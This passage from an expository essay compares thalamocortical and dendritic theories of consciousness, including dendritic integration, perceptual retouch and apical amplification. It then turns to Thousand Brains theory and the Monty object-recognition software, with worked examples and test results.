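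The link appears to depend on metabotropic receptors along the apical dendrite. Most fast signalling between neurons uses ionotropic receptors, which contain a channel that opens within about a millisecond and lets charge into the cell. Metabotropic receptors have no channel, but when a transmitter binds to one, it starts a chain of chemical reactions that changes how the cell's channels behave. This effect is slower and lasts longer, and it can alter a cell's response to other inputs without making the cell fire. Blocking metabotropic receptors, like anaesthesia, left the dendrite active but stopped the cell body from responding to it.

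Dendritic integration theory therefore divides the cell into three compartments rather than two. The basal and apical compartments collect separate inputs, and a coupling zone between them determines whether the apical compartment influences the cell body. Thalamic input controls the coupling zone, so the thalamus would act as a gate. In a 2023 lecture on the theory, however, Larkum uses "gates" for the pyramidal cells themselves, because they control how activity spreads through the brain.

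The gate also depends on acetylcholine, a chemical that the brain releases during waking and dreaming. Drugs that block acetylcholine weakened the coupling. Drugs that block noradrenaline, another chemical of wakefulness, did not weaken it, even though noradrenaline makes the apical dendrite more excitable. Bachmann and colleagues treat the relative roles of these chemicals as an open problem. If acetylcholine is as necessary as thalamic input, the thalamus is one of several things that hold the gate open.

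### The gate in numbers

A simple formula shows how the three parts fit together. It is an illustration, not a law that anyone has measured:

output = B × (1 + g × A)

B is the basal drive, A is the apical input, and g is the thalamic gate, which runs from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). The units are arbitrary.

| Case | B | A | g | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and context, gate open | 10 | 2 | 1 | 30 |
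| Evidence and context, gate closed | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Evidence without context, gate open | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Context without evidence, gate open or closed | 0 | 2 | 1 or 0 | 0 |

With the gate closed, the cell still responds to the senses at 10, which fits the observation that sensory signals still reach the cortex under anaesthesia. It loses the extra 20, which equals B × g × A. This product is zero if any of its three factors is zero, just as C is zero in Bachmann and Hudetz's formula C = L × D if either L or D is zero.

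The cell's output is also the same, 10, whether the gate is closed or no context arrives. The gate would be closed in an anaesthetised animal, and no context would arrive in a waking animal that fails to notice a faint touch. One mechanism can therefore account for both the state of consciousness and its contents.

The formula is a fair approximation of waking perception only. It has no threshold or timing, and it leaves out two things that matter to the theory. First, an unusually strong basal input of 30 would produce an output of 30 even with the gate closed, so the firing rate alone cannot show that a cell is coupled. Larkum suggests that the burst pattern might show it, because other neurons could respond differently to a rapid cluster of spikes than to the same number spread out. Second, sufficiently strong apical input can trigger a calcium spike without any basal drive, whereas the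 formula gives zero. Aru and others have proposed that this happens in dreams, when the brain produces experiences with little sensory input.

### State, contents and what stays unconscious

Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the three parts could be dimensions of the state of consciousness. In ordinary waking perception, the apical and basal compartments both contribute, while in dreaming the apical one dominates. Arousal may correspond to the strength of the thalamic input. This division allows for states that differ in kind as well as in degree.

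The contents of experience depend on which cells are active. Experience continues without gaps because some activity is always circulating between the thalamus and layer 5, even as the participating cells change. A signal has to go round the loop before it becomes conscious, which would explain why experience lags behind the cortex's first response by 100 to 200 milliseconds. It would also explain why people don't perceive events as separate when they follow one another faster than the loop can process them.

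On this theory, anything that bypasses the loop stays unconscious. A speaker hears the finished sentence but has no experience of choosing the grammar. The cerebellum, which helps to control movement, can send its results to the cortex, but it computes them outside the loop. Within the cortex, signals that pass forward through the upper layers without involving layer 5 can influence behaviour but are never experienced. This prediction separates the theory from purely cortical ones, which would allow feedback between cortical areas to produce experience by itself.

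Bachmann and colleagues do not know whether the gate can open in one place while staying closed in another. They call this the key question for further research, and it leaves a gap in the account of contents. Suppose two cells, one tuned to a face and the other to a vase, each have B = 10 and A = 2. If one gate serves the whole cortex, both cells produce 30 when it is open and 10 when it is closed, so the thalamus sets the state but does not select the content. If each cell has its own gate, the face cell could produce 30 while the vase cell produces 10, and the thalamus would then select contents. The evidence for the gate comes from comparing waking with anaesthesia, which cannot distinguish these possibilities. Metabotropic signalling is slow, which suits a general change of state better than moment-to-moment selection but does not rule selection out.

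Even with a single gate, the thalamus could affect contents, because it also contributes to A by sending ordinary excitatory input to the tufts. Bachmann and colleagues sometimes conflate this role with gating when they write that the thalamus controls what enters consciousness.

### Perceptual retouch and the apical dendrite theory

Talis Bachmann had been working towards this combination since the 1980s. His perceptual retouch theory, published in 1984, began with a puzzle about vision called backward masking. If an image appears briefly on a screen and another replaces it about 50 to 100 milliseconds later, people often see only the second image. It is odd that an image can stop people from seeing one that appeared before it.

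Retouch theory solves this with two signals that travel at different speeds. A stimulus sends a fast, specific signal to the cortical cells that represent it, and it also excites the non-specific thalamus, which acts on the same cells later. The cells represent the stimulus unconsciously until the non-specific input "retouches" them. *Binding binding* describes masking as a case where the processing of the target gets relatively little of this retouching.

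Marvan, Polák and colleagues (2021), in *Apical amplification*, give rough figures for the delays. Specific signals reach the cortex about 80 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, and the slower modulatory effects take between 100 and 250 milliseconds. If they take 150, a target shown at time zero produces its specific signal at 80 milliseconds and its modulation at 150. A mask that appears 70 milliseconds after the target produces its own specific signal at 150, exactly when the target's modulation arrives, so the mask benefits from that modulation. If the first image lies beside the second instead of on top of it, the two do not compete for the same cells, and the first acts as a cue that makes the second easier to see. The same delays explain both the masking and the cueing, which counts in the theory's favour.

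Bachmann first thought the two signals were excitation that added up on the same cells, and did not address the state of consciousness. In 2014, Bachmann and Hudetz included the state and proposed that the signals meet in layer 5, with non-specific input on the apical dendrites and specific input nearer the cell body. *How a (sub)Cellular Coincidence Detection Mechanism* (Bachmann, 2015) then used BAC firing to explain masking and related illusions. It also argues that people experience only contents directly, and experience the level of consciousness indirectly, through how clear, intense or fragmentary the contents are. The 2020 theory made the largest change to the role of the thalamus, which now not only supplies extra excitation but also determines whether apical input of any origin affects the cell's output.

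The psychologist David LaBerge came to the apical dendrite through research on attention. In 1997 LaBerge proposed a "triangular circuit" that links the cortical area representing an attended object, a frontal area that controls attention, and the thalamus. LaBerge and Raymond Kasevich developed this into the apical dendrite theory of consciousness in 2007. The theory identifies the basis of consciousness with heightened activity of apical dendrites within a thalamocortical circuit. Marvan and colleagues note that LaBerge's group emphasises brain rhythms and synchronised oscillation. The theory therefore focuses on the apical dendrite, as dendritic integration theory does, but like the resonance theories it emphasises sustained rhythmic activity rather than a gate between the two ends of the cell.

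### Apical amplification without a privileged thalamus

Apical amplification theory uses the same cells and bursts as dendritic integration theory, and Bachmann co-wrote its main statement with Marvan and colleagues. The two theories differ on what the apical input does and where it comes from.

On this theory, the apical dendrite sums its inputs into a single net value, either excitatory or inhibitory. That value can strengthen or weaken the cell's response to a feature, but it carries no information about its many sources. If A in the formula is −0.5, for example, the cell's output falls from 10 to 5. Whether the response is strengthened or weakened, the output still concerns the feature to which the basal dendrites are tuned. Marvan and colleagues therefore prefer the word "amplification" to "integration", which suggests that the apical and basal signals merge.

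They also reject the idea, which they attribute to dendritic integration theory, that the contents of the two inputs must match. Some apical input comes from the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, and a signal about danger cannot resemble a signal about a vertical edge. Cells in higher areas also respond to much larger parts of the scene than the cells they influence. The objection is sound if a match means similar content, but weaker if it means only that the two inputs tend to be active together when the brain's interpretation is right. Marvan and colleagues accept a match in that statistical sense. The formula works equally well for both theories because it contains only the strength of A.

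The disagreement about the thalamus matters more. Marvan and colleagues list it among many sources of apical input, beside higher sensory areas, the prefrontal cortex, the amygdala, regions near the hippocampus and the chemical systems of arousal. They accept that coupling depends partly on the higher-order thalamus, but they stress acetylcholine, noradrenaline and related chemicals, and argue that some of these can substitute for one another. They wrongly claim that dendritic integration theory does not mention noradrenaline, which Bachmann and colleagues discuss at length. The two theories therefore differ over arousal only in emphasis. Their difference of principle is that apical amplification theory doesn't require a cell's output to go to the thalamus and come back.

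A machine without anything like a thalamus would fall further short of dendritic integration theory than of apical amplification. It would lack the gate, the hub and the return path that dendritic integration theory assigns to the thalamus. For apical amplification, it would lack only one source of context and one influence on coupling, and other components might make up for both. Retouch theory and LaBerge's theory are closer to dendritic integration theory on this point, since both make the thalamus part of the mechanism.

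The amplification theorists also distinguish more sharply between a content and its being conscious. In *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells*, Phillips, Bachmann and Storm (2018) endorse the view that the brain can produce a quality such as redness through basal processing before apical influence makes it conscious. Many philosophers would object that redness nobody experiences is not redness in the relevant sense. Phillips, Bachmann and colleagues later applied the same mechanism to attention, working memory and the use of context to resolve ambiguity in *Cellular psychology*. This raises the possibility that apical amplification explains how the brain uses context but not why there is experience.

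### Necessary, sufficient or identical?

The clearest claim of dendritic integration theory is that consciousness requires coupling inside layer-5 neurons. Bachmann and colleagues write that conscious perception or thought "requires the loop between the apical and the somatic compartments" and the non-specific thalamus. The somatic compartment is the part around the cell body. Aru and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that cortical processing without layer-5 pyramidal neurons would be unconscious. A single well-established case of experience without the coupling would refute this form of the theory.

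Bachmann and colleagues assume that humans and other mammals share the same basic machinery, and their evidence comes from mammals. That evidence can support the claim that a mammal needs this loop to be conscious, but it can't show that every possible conscious being needs it, just as a study of mammals couldn't show that breathing requires lungs. Aru, Larkum and Shine nevertheless draw on thalamocortical theories in *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience* when they argue that large language models are unlikely to be conscious soon.

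Apical coupling is not sufficient for consciousness. In the 1999 experiment, all 27 cells produced bursts when their two ends received input together, but they were in slices of tissue that nobody would call conscious. Fernandez Pujol and colleagues, comparing the theories from outside, also read dendritic integration theory as saying that an engaged coupling zone is necessary but not sufficient for conscious perception. The whole loop, with many coupled cells whose output reaches the thalamus and returns, is a more plausible candidate for a sufficient condition. Bachmann and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the interaction forms the basis for "igniting contents into consciousness", but they don't say how many cells it takes or for how long.

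A still stronger claim would be that consciousness is the integration of the two streams, rather than something that accompanies it. Aru and colleagues wrote in 2023, in a passage quoted by Closer To Truth, that consciousness is "heavily influenced by, or possibly even synonymous with," this integration. "Heavily influenced by" is a much weaker claim than "synonymous with," and almost no one would dispute it, because many things heavily influence consciousness, including blood sugar. Suzuki and Aru (2025) still put the matter as a question in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?* "Psychic cells" was the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal's name for pyramidal neurons.

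Bachmann and colleagues deny that the thalamus is "simply" an enabling factor, arguing that it controls which represented contents enter consciousness. That is not quite enough to make it constitutive, because the thalamus could control what enters a process without being part of it. The return path gives them a better argument. If conscious processing *is* the circulation of activity between layer 5 and the thalamus, the thalamus is as much a part of it as the cortex. The theory's wording favours this reading, but the evidence about the gate would be equally compatible with a thalamus that only enables a cortical process.

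### The dendritic conditions

The conditions below state the theory as a claim about what is necessary for consciousness. Apical amplification theory shares conditions 1 to 3 and needs some version of condition 4, but not necessarily a thalamic one. It does not require conditions 5 to 8.

1. **Two separate inputs.** Each unit receives evidence at one site and context at another, and processes them separately before they interact.
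2. **Amplification.** Context greatly increases the unit's response to evidence when the two coincide. In waking perception, context alone has little effect on the output.
3. **Selective context.** The context comes from many distant sources, and it strengthens some units and not others according to what is relevant or expected.
4. **A gate.** A further signal controls whether context can affect the output. When the gate is closed, the unit still responds to evidence.
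5. **Control by a hub.** The higher-order thalamus, or a counterpart of it, supplies a signal that the gate needs.
6. **Output to the hub.** The units that combine evidence and context also drive the hub, so that it receives the combined result.
7. **Return and broadcast.** The hub sends signals back to the context sites of the units that drove it, and also to units across the rest of the system.
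8. **Continued circulation.** Activity goes round the loop for long enough to sustain a content, and the loop remains active as one content gives way to another.

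## Thousand Brains theory and the Monty software

Thousand Brains theory is about how the cortex learns what things are and where they are, not about consciousness. In the 2025 version of the theory, the thalamus is essential to that learning. Monty, the software based on the theory, has no thalamus. Its designers built the thalamus's functions into Monty's counterpart of the cortical column.

Jeff Hawkins developed the theory with colleagues at Numenta, a company that studies the cortex to build AI. The Thousand Brains Project grew out of that work and is now a non-profit. The theory builds on Mountcastle's idea of a repeating column, and the project named Monty after him.

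### One column, whole objects

Hawkins and colleagues propose that every cortical column learns complete objects, even in the primary sensory areas. On the usual account of vision, early cortical areas detect edges, later ones combine them into shapes, and only the last areas recognise objects. A column receives input from only a small patch of skin or retina, so to learn a whole object it has to combine what the patch senses with how the patch moves. For example, a fingertip might feel a curved rim, move four centimetres down and feel the top of a handle. Few objects with a curved rim have a handle in that position, so the combination helps identify the object.

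The theory divides this work among the layers. Cells in layer 6a represent the patch's location on the object, much as grid cells near the hippocampus represent an animal's location in a room. Cells in layer 6b represent the patch's orientation relative to the object. Layer 4 pairs each sensed feature with its location. Layer 3 represents the object as a whole, so its activity stays steady while activity in layers 4 and 6a changes with every movement. After each movement, the column updates the location by adding the distance and direction travelled, a process called path integration.

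Several columns usually sense the same object at once, and long-range connections between their layer-3 cells let them identify it together. Hawkins and colleagues call this voting. It would explain why the primary areas for touch and vision connect directly to each other, which would make little sense if those areas represented only edges and textures.

There is little direct evidence that primary sensory areas contain models of whole objects. Some cells in early visual areas respond to an edge differently depending on which side of it the object lies. Most researchers attribute this to feedback from higher areas, while Hawkins and colleagues attribute it to a model in the column itself. They argue that the usual experiments would miss such models, which should show up only when an awake animal freely explores an object it already knows. They may be right, but this also means the theory's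 boldest claim is still largely untested.

### The thalamus as pose converter

Path integration goes wrong if the column represents the movement and the object in different sets of directions. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of reading with the head tilted by 20 degrees. The eyes rotate slightly the opposite way, but most of the tilt remains, so the letters reach the retina at an unfamiliar angle. An eye movement that is horizontal relative to the head is no longer horizontal relative to the text. People can still read the page, and it doesn't seem rotated to them.

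Hawkins and colleagues put no figures on the resulting error, but it is easy to calculate. Let the first coordinate run along the line of text and the second run up the page. With the head upright, an eye movement that shifts the gaze 1 cm to the right is (1, 0) on the page. If the reader tilts the head 20 degrees to the left, the same movement relative to the head becomes (cos 20°, sin 20°) on the page, or about (0.94, 0.34). A column that ignores the tilt and adds (1, 0) ten times puts the gaze at (10, 0), when it is really at about (9.4, 3.4). The error is the distance between these points:

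√((10 − 9.40)² + (0 − 3.42)²) ≈ 3.5 cm

If the lines of text are half a centimetre apart, the column is wrong by almost seven lines.

Hawkins and colleagues propose that relay cells in the thalamus make the correction. Layer 6b sends the thalamus the sensor's current orientation relative to the object, and the relay cells use it to rotate both the features and the movements before passing them to the cortex. Each column needs its own correction because two fingertips can turn independently while touching the same object. This is a thalamocortical loop, since the column's output determines how the thalamus transforms the column's next input.

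Commands to the muscles must be converted in the opposite direction. A column might plan a movement to the next word along the line, but the eye muscles require a direction relative to the head. These commands do not pass through the thalamus to reach the movement centres, so Hawkins and colleagues assign this conversion to the large layer-5 output cells, which also receive input from layer 6b. A copy of the command does go through the thalamus to the next cortical area, and the thalamic relay cells would rotate it to match the object that area is representing.

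The reading example shows that the brain corrects for tilt somewhere between the retina and its memory of letters, but not that the thalamus does it. The thalamus is a reasonable candidate because nearly all sensory input passes through it, and because the proposal would give the many fibres from layer 6 something specific to do. Still, there are three difficulties:

- **The relay cells.** Cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus respond mainly to small spots of light and mostly have little preference for orientation. To rotate an edge, the thalamus would have to send the signal from each spot to a different place in the cortex, and Hawkins and colleagues do not describe a circuit that could do this.
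- **The strength of the instruction.** They accept that layer 6 only modulates relay cells. Rotating an edge changes the content of the signal, which a modulator should leave alone.
- **The route.** The theory needs layer 6b to reach first-order nuclei as well as higher-order ones. One of the studies that Hawkins and colleagues cite found that a subset of layer-6b cells in mice projects selectively to higher-order nuclei.

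The proposal is testable. If relay cells correct for tilt, a cell in the primary visual cortex should keep responding to the same edge of a familiar object when the animal tilts its head, even though the edge's image has rotated on the retina.

### Parts, wholes and timing

The thalamus also plays a role when one object is part of another, such as a logo on a cup. Hawkins and colleagues suppose that a lower column represents the logo while a higher column, sensing the same spot, represents the cup. Layer 3 of the lower column sends "logo" to the higher column as a feature at that spot, and feedback from the higher column supplies the matching location on the logo. Because the two columns learn this link one location at a time, they can also learn a logo that bends in the middle.

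The cup model must also include the logo's angle relative to the cup, which the thalamus would calculate by subtraction. The nucleus that drives the higher column receives layer-6b input from both columns. Suppose the eye is turned 110 degrees relative to the logo and 20 degrees relative to the cup, so the logo is at 90 degrees to the cup. If the cup turns by 30 degrees, the two angles become 140 and 50, but the difference is still 90. The higher column needs to learn this constant difference. Hawkins and colleagues think the thalamus also calculates relative size, though they call this a best guess.

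The thalamus is therefore part of the computation. In an earlier Numenta podcast, Hawkins described it as "like an extra layer of cells" belonging to the cortex.

The Thousand Brains Project's *Object Behaviors* adds another role for the thalamus, in modeling things that change over time, such as a stapler that opens and closes. It proposes that each column has a second model, which stores changes at locations instead of fixed features and needs to represent how long each change takes. Matrix cells in the thalamus would act as a kind of countdown clock, sending a timing signal to layer 1, where it reaches the apical dendrites of layer-3 cells. Dendritic integration theory also has a widespread thalamic signal reaching apical dendrites, but that signal controls whether context can affect the cell at all, while the one in *Object Behaviors* carries one piece of context, the time.

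### How Monty recognises an object

*The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes Monty's design. Monty has sensor modules, learning modules and a motor system, which communicate through a standard message format called the Cortical Messaging Protocol. Every message contains a pose (a location and an orientation) and can also contain features such as colour.

A sensor module turns raw data into such a message. Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, used simulated cameras that measure colour and depth. Each sensor module received a zoomed-in patch of 64 by 64 pixels but sent only the location and colour of the patch's central point and which way the surface faced and curved there. The module gives the pose in body-centred coordinates, which all components share.

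The learning module is Monty's counterpart of a cortical column, but it contains no simulated neurons. It stores an object as a set of points in ordinary three-dimensional coordinates, each with a surface orientation and features. It learns by adding points to the set. Leadholm and colleagues compare this to Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together.

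To recognise an object, the module keeps a large set of hypotheses. Each one consists of an object, a rotation R of that object relative to the body, a location x on the object and an evidence score. When the sensor moves by v in body coordinates, the module updates the location in each hypothesis:

new x = old x + R⁻¹v

R⁻¹ reverses the supposed rotation, converting the movement into the object's own coordinates. The module also applies R⁻¹ to the sensed surface orientation and compares the result with the stored points near the new location. A good match raises the hypothesis's evidence score and a poor one lowers it. A matching colour can also raise the score, but a wrong colour cannot lower it, so shape matters more. The module stops when one hypothesis leads all others by a set margin.

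The module infers an object's possible rotations from its first observation. In two dimensions, for example, if it has stored an edge at 30 degrees and now senses one at 50, the object may have turned by 20. Because the rotations don't come from a fixed list, Monty can recognise an object at an angle it has never encountered.

In the theory, the thalamus prevents the location error in the head-tilt example, but in Monty the error arises in every hypothesis with the wrong rotation and helps the learning module reject it. Suppose a page has turned by 20 degrees relative to the body, and a module has one hypothesis with the correct rotation and another with no rotation. After ten movements of 1 cm, the two hypotheses place the sensor 3.5 cm apart on the page. The wrong hypothesis then predicts features that the sensor does not detect, so it loses evidence.

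It is practical to do the rotation inside the learning module because Monty tracks thousands of hypotheses, and each needs its own version of the movement. A single converter outside the module would need access to all of them. The biological theory faces a similar problem, because a column that has not yet recognised an object has no single orientation to send to the thalamus.

### Voting, top-down bias and goal states

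Learning modules in Monty also vote. For example, one module might receive input from a left finger and another from a right finger. If the left finger is on the rim of a mug that faces a certain way, the distance between the fingers implies that the right one should be on the handle. The first module computes this expected location for each of its leading hypotheses and sends the results to the second module, which raises the evidence for any of its own hypotheses that place the right finger nearby. Two modules that sense parts of a mug therefore support each other only if the parts are in the right places.

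The design also includes top-down bias, which corresponds to feedback between cortical areas. A higher module that has recognised a mug with a logo can bias a lower module's hypotheses towards the logo. Leadholm and colleagues did not test hierarchies of modules, so their results do not show how well this works.

A learning module can also propose where the sensor should go next by sending a message called a goal state. To tell a mug from a soup can, the module overlays its stored models of the two and finds the point on the mug that is farthest from any point on the can, which will be on the handle. If several modules send goal states, the motor system picks the one with the highest confidence and turns it into commands for the camera or robot. The motor system also has simple routines of its own, such as reversing the last movement when the sensor slips off the object.

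### Where Monty does the work of the thalamus

No component of Monty corresponds to a thalamus. Most of the jobs that the theory gives to the thalamus take place inside learning modules.

| Job | In the theory | In Monty |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating sensed features and movements to match the object | Thalamic relay cells, under instruction from layer 6b | The learning module, once for each hypothesis |
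| Finding the angle of a part relative to the whole | A higher-order nucleus that compares two columns | The higher learning module, which rotates the part's pose into its own coordinates |
| Converting planned movements into commands | Layer-5 output cells | The learning module puts the goal in body coordinates, and the motor system turns it into commands |
| Timing changes in an object | Matrix cells that project to layer 1 | A planned timer |

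Monty's sensor module is the closest counterpart to a first-order thalamic nucleus, since it sits between the sensor and the learning module and converts coordinates. But in the system Leadholm and colleagues describe, the learning module sends no instructions back to the sensor module. The learning module affects its own next input only by moving the sensor, so the loop runs through the outside world. The higher-order thalamus has even less of a counterpart, because learning modules send messages directly to one another.

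In a reply to a user named Ely on the project's forum, another member compared the link between learning modules and the messaging protocol to the loops between cortex and thalamus. The comparison is that member's own, and it is loose because a protocol specifies the form of messages but, unlike the thalamus, does not receive, change or return signals.

### Attention, gating and global signals

Monty selects among signals in several places. A sensor module can withhold an observation until the features have changed enough to be worth reporting. A learning module stops updating hypotheses that have fallen too far behind the leading one, and the motor system acts on only one goal state at a time. Each mechanism saves computation or settles a conflict at one point in the system, but none controls how strongly context affects all the learning modules at once.

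Monty also has nothing like waking and sleep. The closest it comes to a change of state is the difference between learning and recognition, which the researchers controlled in the experiments. They gave Monty the correct name and rotation of each object during learning but not during testing.

The Thousand Brains Project's *Global Interval Timer* describes a planned timer, separate from Monty's existing components, that would broadcast the time since the last significant event to many or all of the learning modules. A learning or sensor module that detects such an event could reset it. Like the non-specific thalamus, the timer would send its signal widely and receive signals back from its targets. But it would broadcast only elapsed time, and the plan does not have it switch the modules between states or regulate their other inputs.

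Attention is a more recent concern. *The Legend of Monty* (2025), a Thousand Brains Project talk on the software's history, has chapters on attention and on saliency, the degree to which part of a scene stands out. Monty's main experiments presented one object at a time, so attention will matter more as the tasks become harder. Choosing which object to examine is also a form of selection, but a system can do it without a global signal that turns context on or off.

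### What Monty can do

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on 77 household objects in simulation, including mugs, cutlery and food boxes. Monty first learned each object from 14 angles, corresponding to the faces and corners of a cube. It then had to identify the objects and their rotations under increasingly difficult conditions.

| Condition | Objects identified | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
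| Familiar rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise added to the sensed features and locations | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new rotations and every object the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last result is the most informative. Monty identified almost three-quarters of the objects even though it had never encountered them in that colour and some differ mainly in their labels, so it was evidently relying on shape. The rotation errors are slightly lower than they would be on a stricter measure, because they cover only correctly identified objects and, for symmetrical objects, use the equivalent rotation closest to the true one.

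Movement and voting mainly make recognition faster. With a finger-like sensor that follows surfaces, choosing movements to test hypotheses raised accuracy from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28. The gains were small partly because following the surface already worked well. Voting helped more, as Monty needed far fewer steps when the researchers added learning modules, with about the same accuracy.

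Monty also learns from little data. After a single view of each object, it identified about half of the objects at new angles, compared with about 30 per cent for a vision transformer (a standard neural network for images) trained from scratch. After eight views, Monty identified 88 per cent, but its estimates of their rotation were still off by 46 degrees on average. A transformer pretrained on 14 million images matched Monty at identifying objects but not at estimating their rotation.

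The contrast was sharper when the systems learned the 77 objects one after another. Monty's accuracy fell only slightly, while the transformer largely forgot earlier objects as it learned new ones. Monty stores each object separately, so learning a new one leaves the old ones unchanged. Its memory and the computation it needs for recognition therefore grow with each object. Leadholm and colleagues reply that Monty still had only about 4 million stored values at the end, against 86 million in the transformer, and that an earlier model of the same general kind resisted forgetting with a fixed capacity.

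They also estimate that training Monty took about 528 million times less computation than training the pre-trained transformer. That figure includes the transformer's training on thousands of other categories, which Monty cannot recognise. Monty's designers also gave it the advantages of three-dimensional coordinates, accurate depth and the rules for rotating objects. The comparison is good evidence that built-in spatial structure reduces the computation needed to learn this task, but weaker evidence that a system like Monty could replace neural networks on other tasks.

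The tests did not cover moving objects, objects made of other objects, learning without labels, or actions that change the world. The project has since been working on some of these. *The Legend of Monty* includes chapters on compositional models, a robot hackathon and ultrasound. The models of changing objects in *Object Behaviors* are still a proposal, and Monty's sensor modules would first need a way to detect change.

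### The earlier neuron model

Numenta's earlier work was much closer to biology. In 2016, Hawkins and Subutai Ahmad published *Why neurons have thousands of synapses*, which models the pyramidal neuron as having three groups of inputs. Those close to the cell body can make the cell fire, those farther out on the basal dendrites carry context from nearby cells, and those on the apical dendrite carry feedback, such as expectations from higher areas.

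In this model, apical input and distant basal input each prepare the cell to fire without making it fire. When a dendrite detects a familiar pattern, it raises the voltage at the cell body to just below the firing threshold. If driving input then arrives, the prepared cell fires slightly sooner than its neighbours and inhibits them before they can fire.

Suppose three neighbouring cells all respond to the musical note G. The opening of one tune prepares the first cell, so it alone fires when G arrives. The opening of another tune prepares the second cell instead. The network can therefore represent G differently in each tune and predict a different next note. If G is unexpected, no cell has been prepared, and all three fire.

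In dendritic integration theory, a cell fires a burst when driving input matches context, whereas in Hawkins and Ahmad's model a match leaves fewer cells active and a failed prediction produces the larger response. Hawkins and Ahmad knew of Larkum's experiments and regarded the interaction between the two ends of the cell as an open question. Their assumption fits cases where apical input arrives alone, but it omits the burst. Their model also has no separate signal that opens or closes the path from the apical dendrite to the cell body.

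*Object Behaviors* still relies on this earlier work to explain how layer 3 could learn sequences. Monty's learning modules do not use that work, so Monty has neither the prepared cells of the 2016 model nor the bursting cells of dendritic integration theory.

### Why the builders leave biological detail out

Monty's builders want to reproduce what columns do, and they treat the brain's way of doing it as one option among several. *The Thousand Brains Project* describes the goal as AI that uses "the same principles as the human brain". *Object Behaviors* states explicitly that its method could run on other mechanisms and would still work if the proposed match with the cortical layers turned out to be wrong.

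There is also a practical reason to leave out biological detail. Leadholm and colleagues note that earlier, more biological models of the same ideas had handled only invented objects or simple flat images, such as handwritten digits. They wanted to show that the principles work on realistic three-dimensional objects. A computer can store exact coordinates and multiply by a rotation matrix directly, so simulating grid cells or relay cells would add work without an obvious benefit for this task.

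Requiring every module to simulate particular cell types would also defeat much of the purpose of Monty's modularity. The Thousand Brains Project's *Long-Term Goals and Principles* invites other developers to write their own sensor and learning modules, which will work together as long as they follow the messaging protocol.

These are good reasons if the aim is to recognise objects, but they justify leaving out the thalamus only to the extent that its role is the one described in Thousand Brains theory. Rotating a movement gives the same result in code as in a relay cell, so Monty loses nothing by doing it without a thalamus. But Monty's developers did not find substitutes for the thalamic gate of dendritic integration theory or the shared rhythm of Llinás and Ribary's theory, since neither was part of the theory they set out to implement.

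## Does the thalamus shape conscious contents or only keep the cortex awake?

How much these omissions from Monty matter depends on what the thalamus does in a living brain. Everyone in this debate accepts that people need a working thalamus to be awake, but they disagree about whether it also affects what people experience.

### The case for the cortex

People who think the conscious process occurs only in the cortex can accept all the clinical facts that loop theorists cite. In their view, the thalamus enables this process but is not part of it. They can argue that damage to the intralaminar nuclei causes coma because the cortex loses excitation it needs, much as it would fail without blood. Damage to the lateral geniculate nucleus causes blindness because signals from the eyes no longer reach the cortex. Cutting the optic nerves also causes blindness, and few people think the optic nerves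 are part of conscious experience.

The cortex also holds the kind of detail that experience seems to have. For *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025), Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues showed 256 people clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Some were patients with electrodes in their brains. Using activity at the back of the cortex, a computer could tell faces from objects with more than 95 per cent accuracy for roughly as long as the picture stayed on the screen. Using activity in the prefrontal cortex, it could do so with about 70 per cent accuracy, and only for 0.2 to 0.4 seconds.

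The main cortical theories differ in how large a role they give the thalamus. Global workspace theorists hold that a content becomes conscious when higher sensory, parietal and especially prefrontal areas abruptly amplify it and make it available to the rest of the brain, an event they call ignition. Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, describe this broadcast as travelling partly through thalamocortical loops. On this account, the thalamus is one route among several, and other connections between the same areas could presumably do its job. Koster and Mo suggest that the strong synapses of the transthalamic pathways help trigger ignition, and a workspace theorist could agree without giving the thalamus any special status.

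Recurrent processing theorists need the thalamus even less. They think experience is feedback among sensory areas of the cortex, so the thalamus only has to deliver the first signal and keep the cells excitable. Integrated information theorists identify consciousness with whichever network has the most integrated information, a measure of how far the network acts on itself as a whole rather than as separate parts. They expect to find that network mainly at the back of the cortex, which makes the thalamus a background condition. The theory would still count thalamic cells as part of the network if adding them raised the measure, but nobody can calculate the measure for a real brain.

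Two of these theories did badly in Ferrante and colleagues' experiment, which supporters of both helped design. Workspace theorists had predicted a second ignition when each picture disappeared, but it was generally absent. The prefrontal cortex also carried almost no information about which way a face was turned. Integrated information theorists had predicted sustained synchrony within the back of the cortex, but that was absent too. None of the predictions concerned the thalamus, so the failures do not favour a thalamocortical theory.

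The best argument that the thalamus only keeps the cortex awake concerns faint stimuli. Most experiments on awareness use images or touches so weak that people notice them about half the time. The cortex's excitability varies from second to second, and people are more likely to notice a weak stimulus when it is high. So even if the thalamus only regulated excitability, its activity would differ between noticed and missed trials, and stimulating it would change how many stimuli people noticed. Both results are easy to mistake for evidence that the thalamus shapes conscious contents.

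### What would tell the two views apart

The thalamus could shape conscious contents by selecting among those the cortex has worked out, or by supplying some of the detail itself. If it does either, its effects on perception should depend on what the stimulus is or where it appears. If it only enables the cortex, those effects should be much the same for all stimuli.

| What researchers measure | If the thalamus only enables | If the thalamus shapes contents |
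|---|---|---|
| Thalamic activity on seen and missed trials | Differs in the same way for every stimulus | Also differs with what the person sees |
| Perception when they disturb a higher-order nucleus | Gets worse for everything | Changes for some stimuli and not others |
| Alertness during the disturbance | Changes along with perception | Can stay the same |
| Time at which thalamic activity predicts seeing | Often before the stimulus | After the stimulus, and no later than the cortical activity tied to seeing |

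No single row is decisive. For example, attention can favour one side of the visual field even when the person is aware of nothing there. But a result that met all four conditions in the right-hand column would be hard to explain by excitability.

### Recordings from the human thalamus

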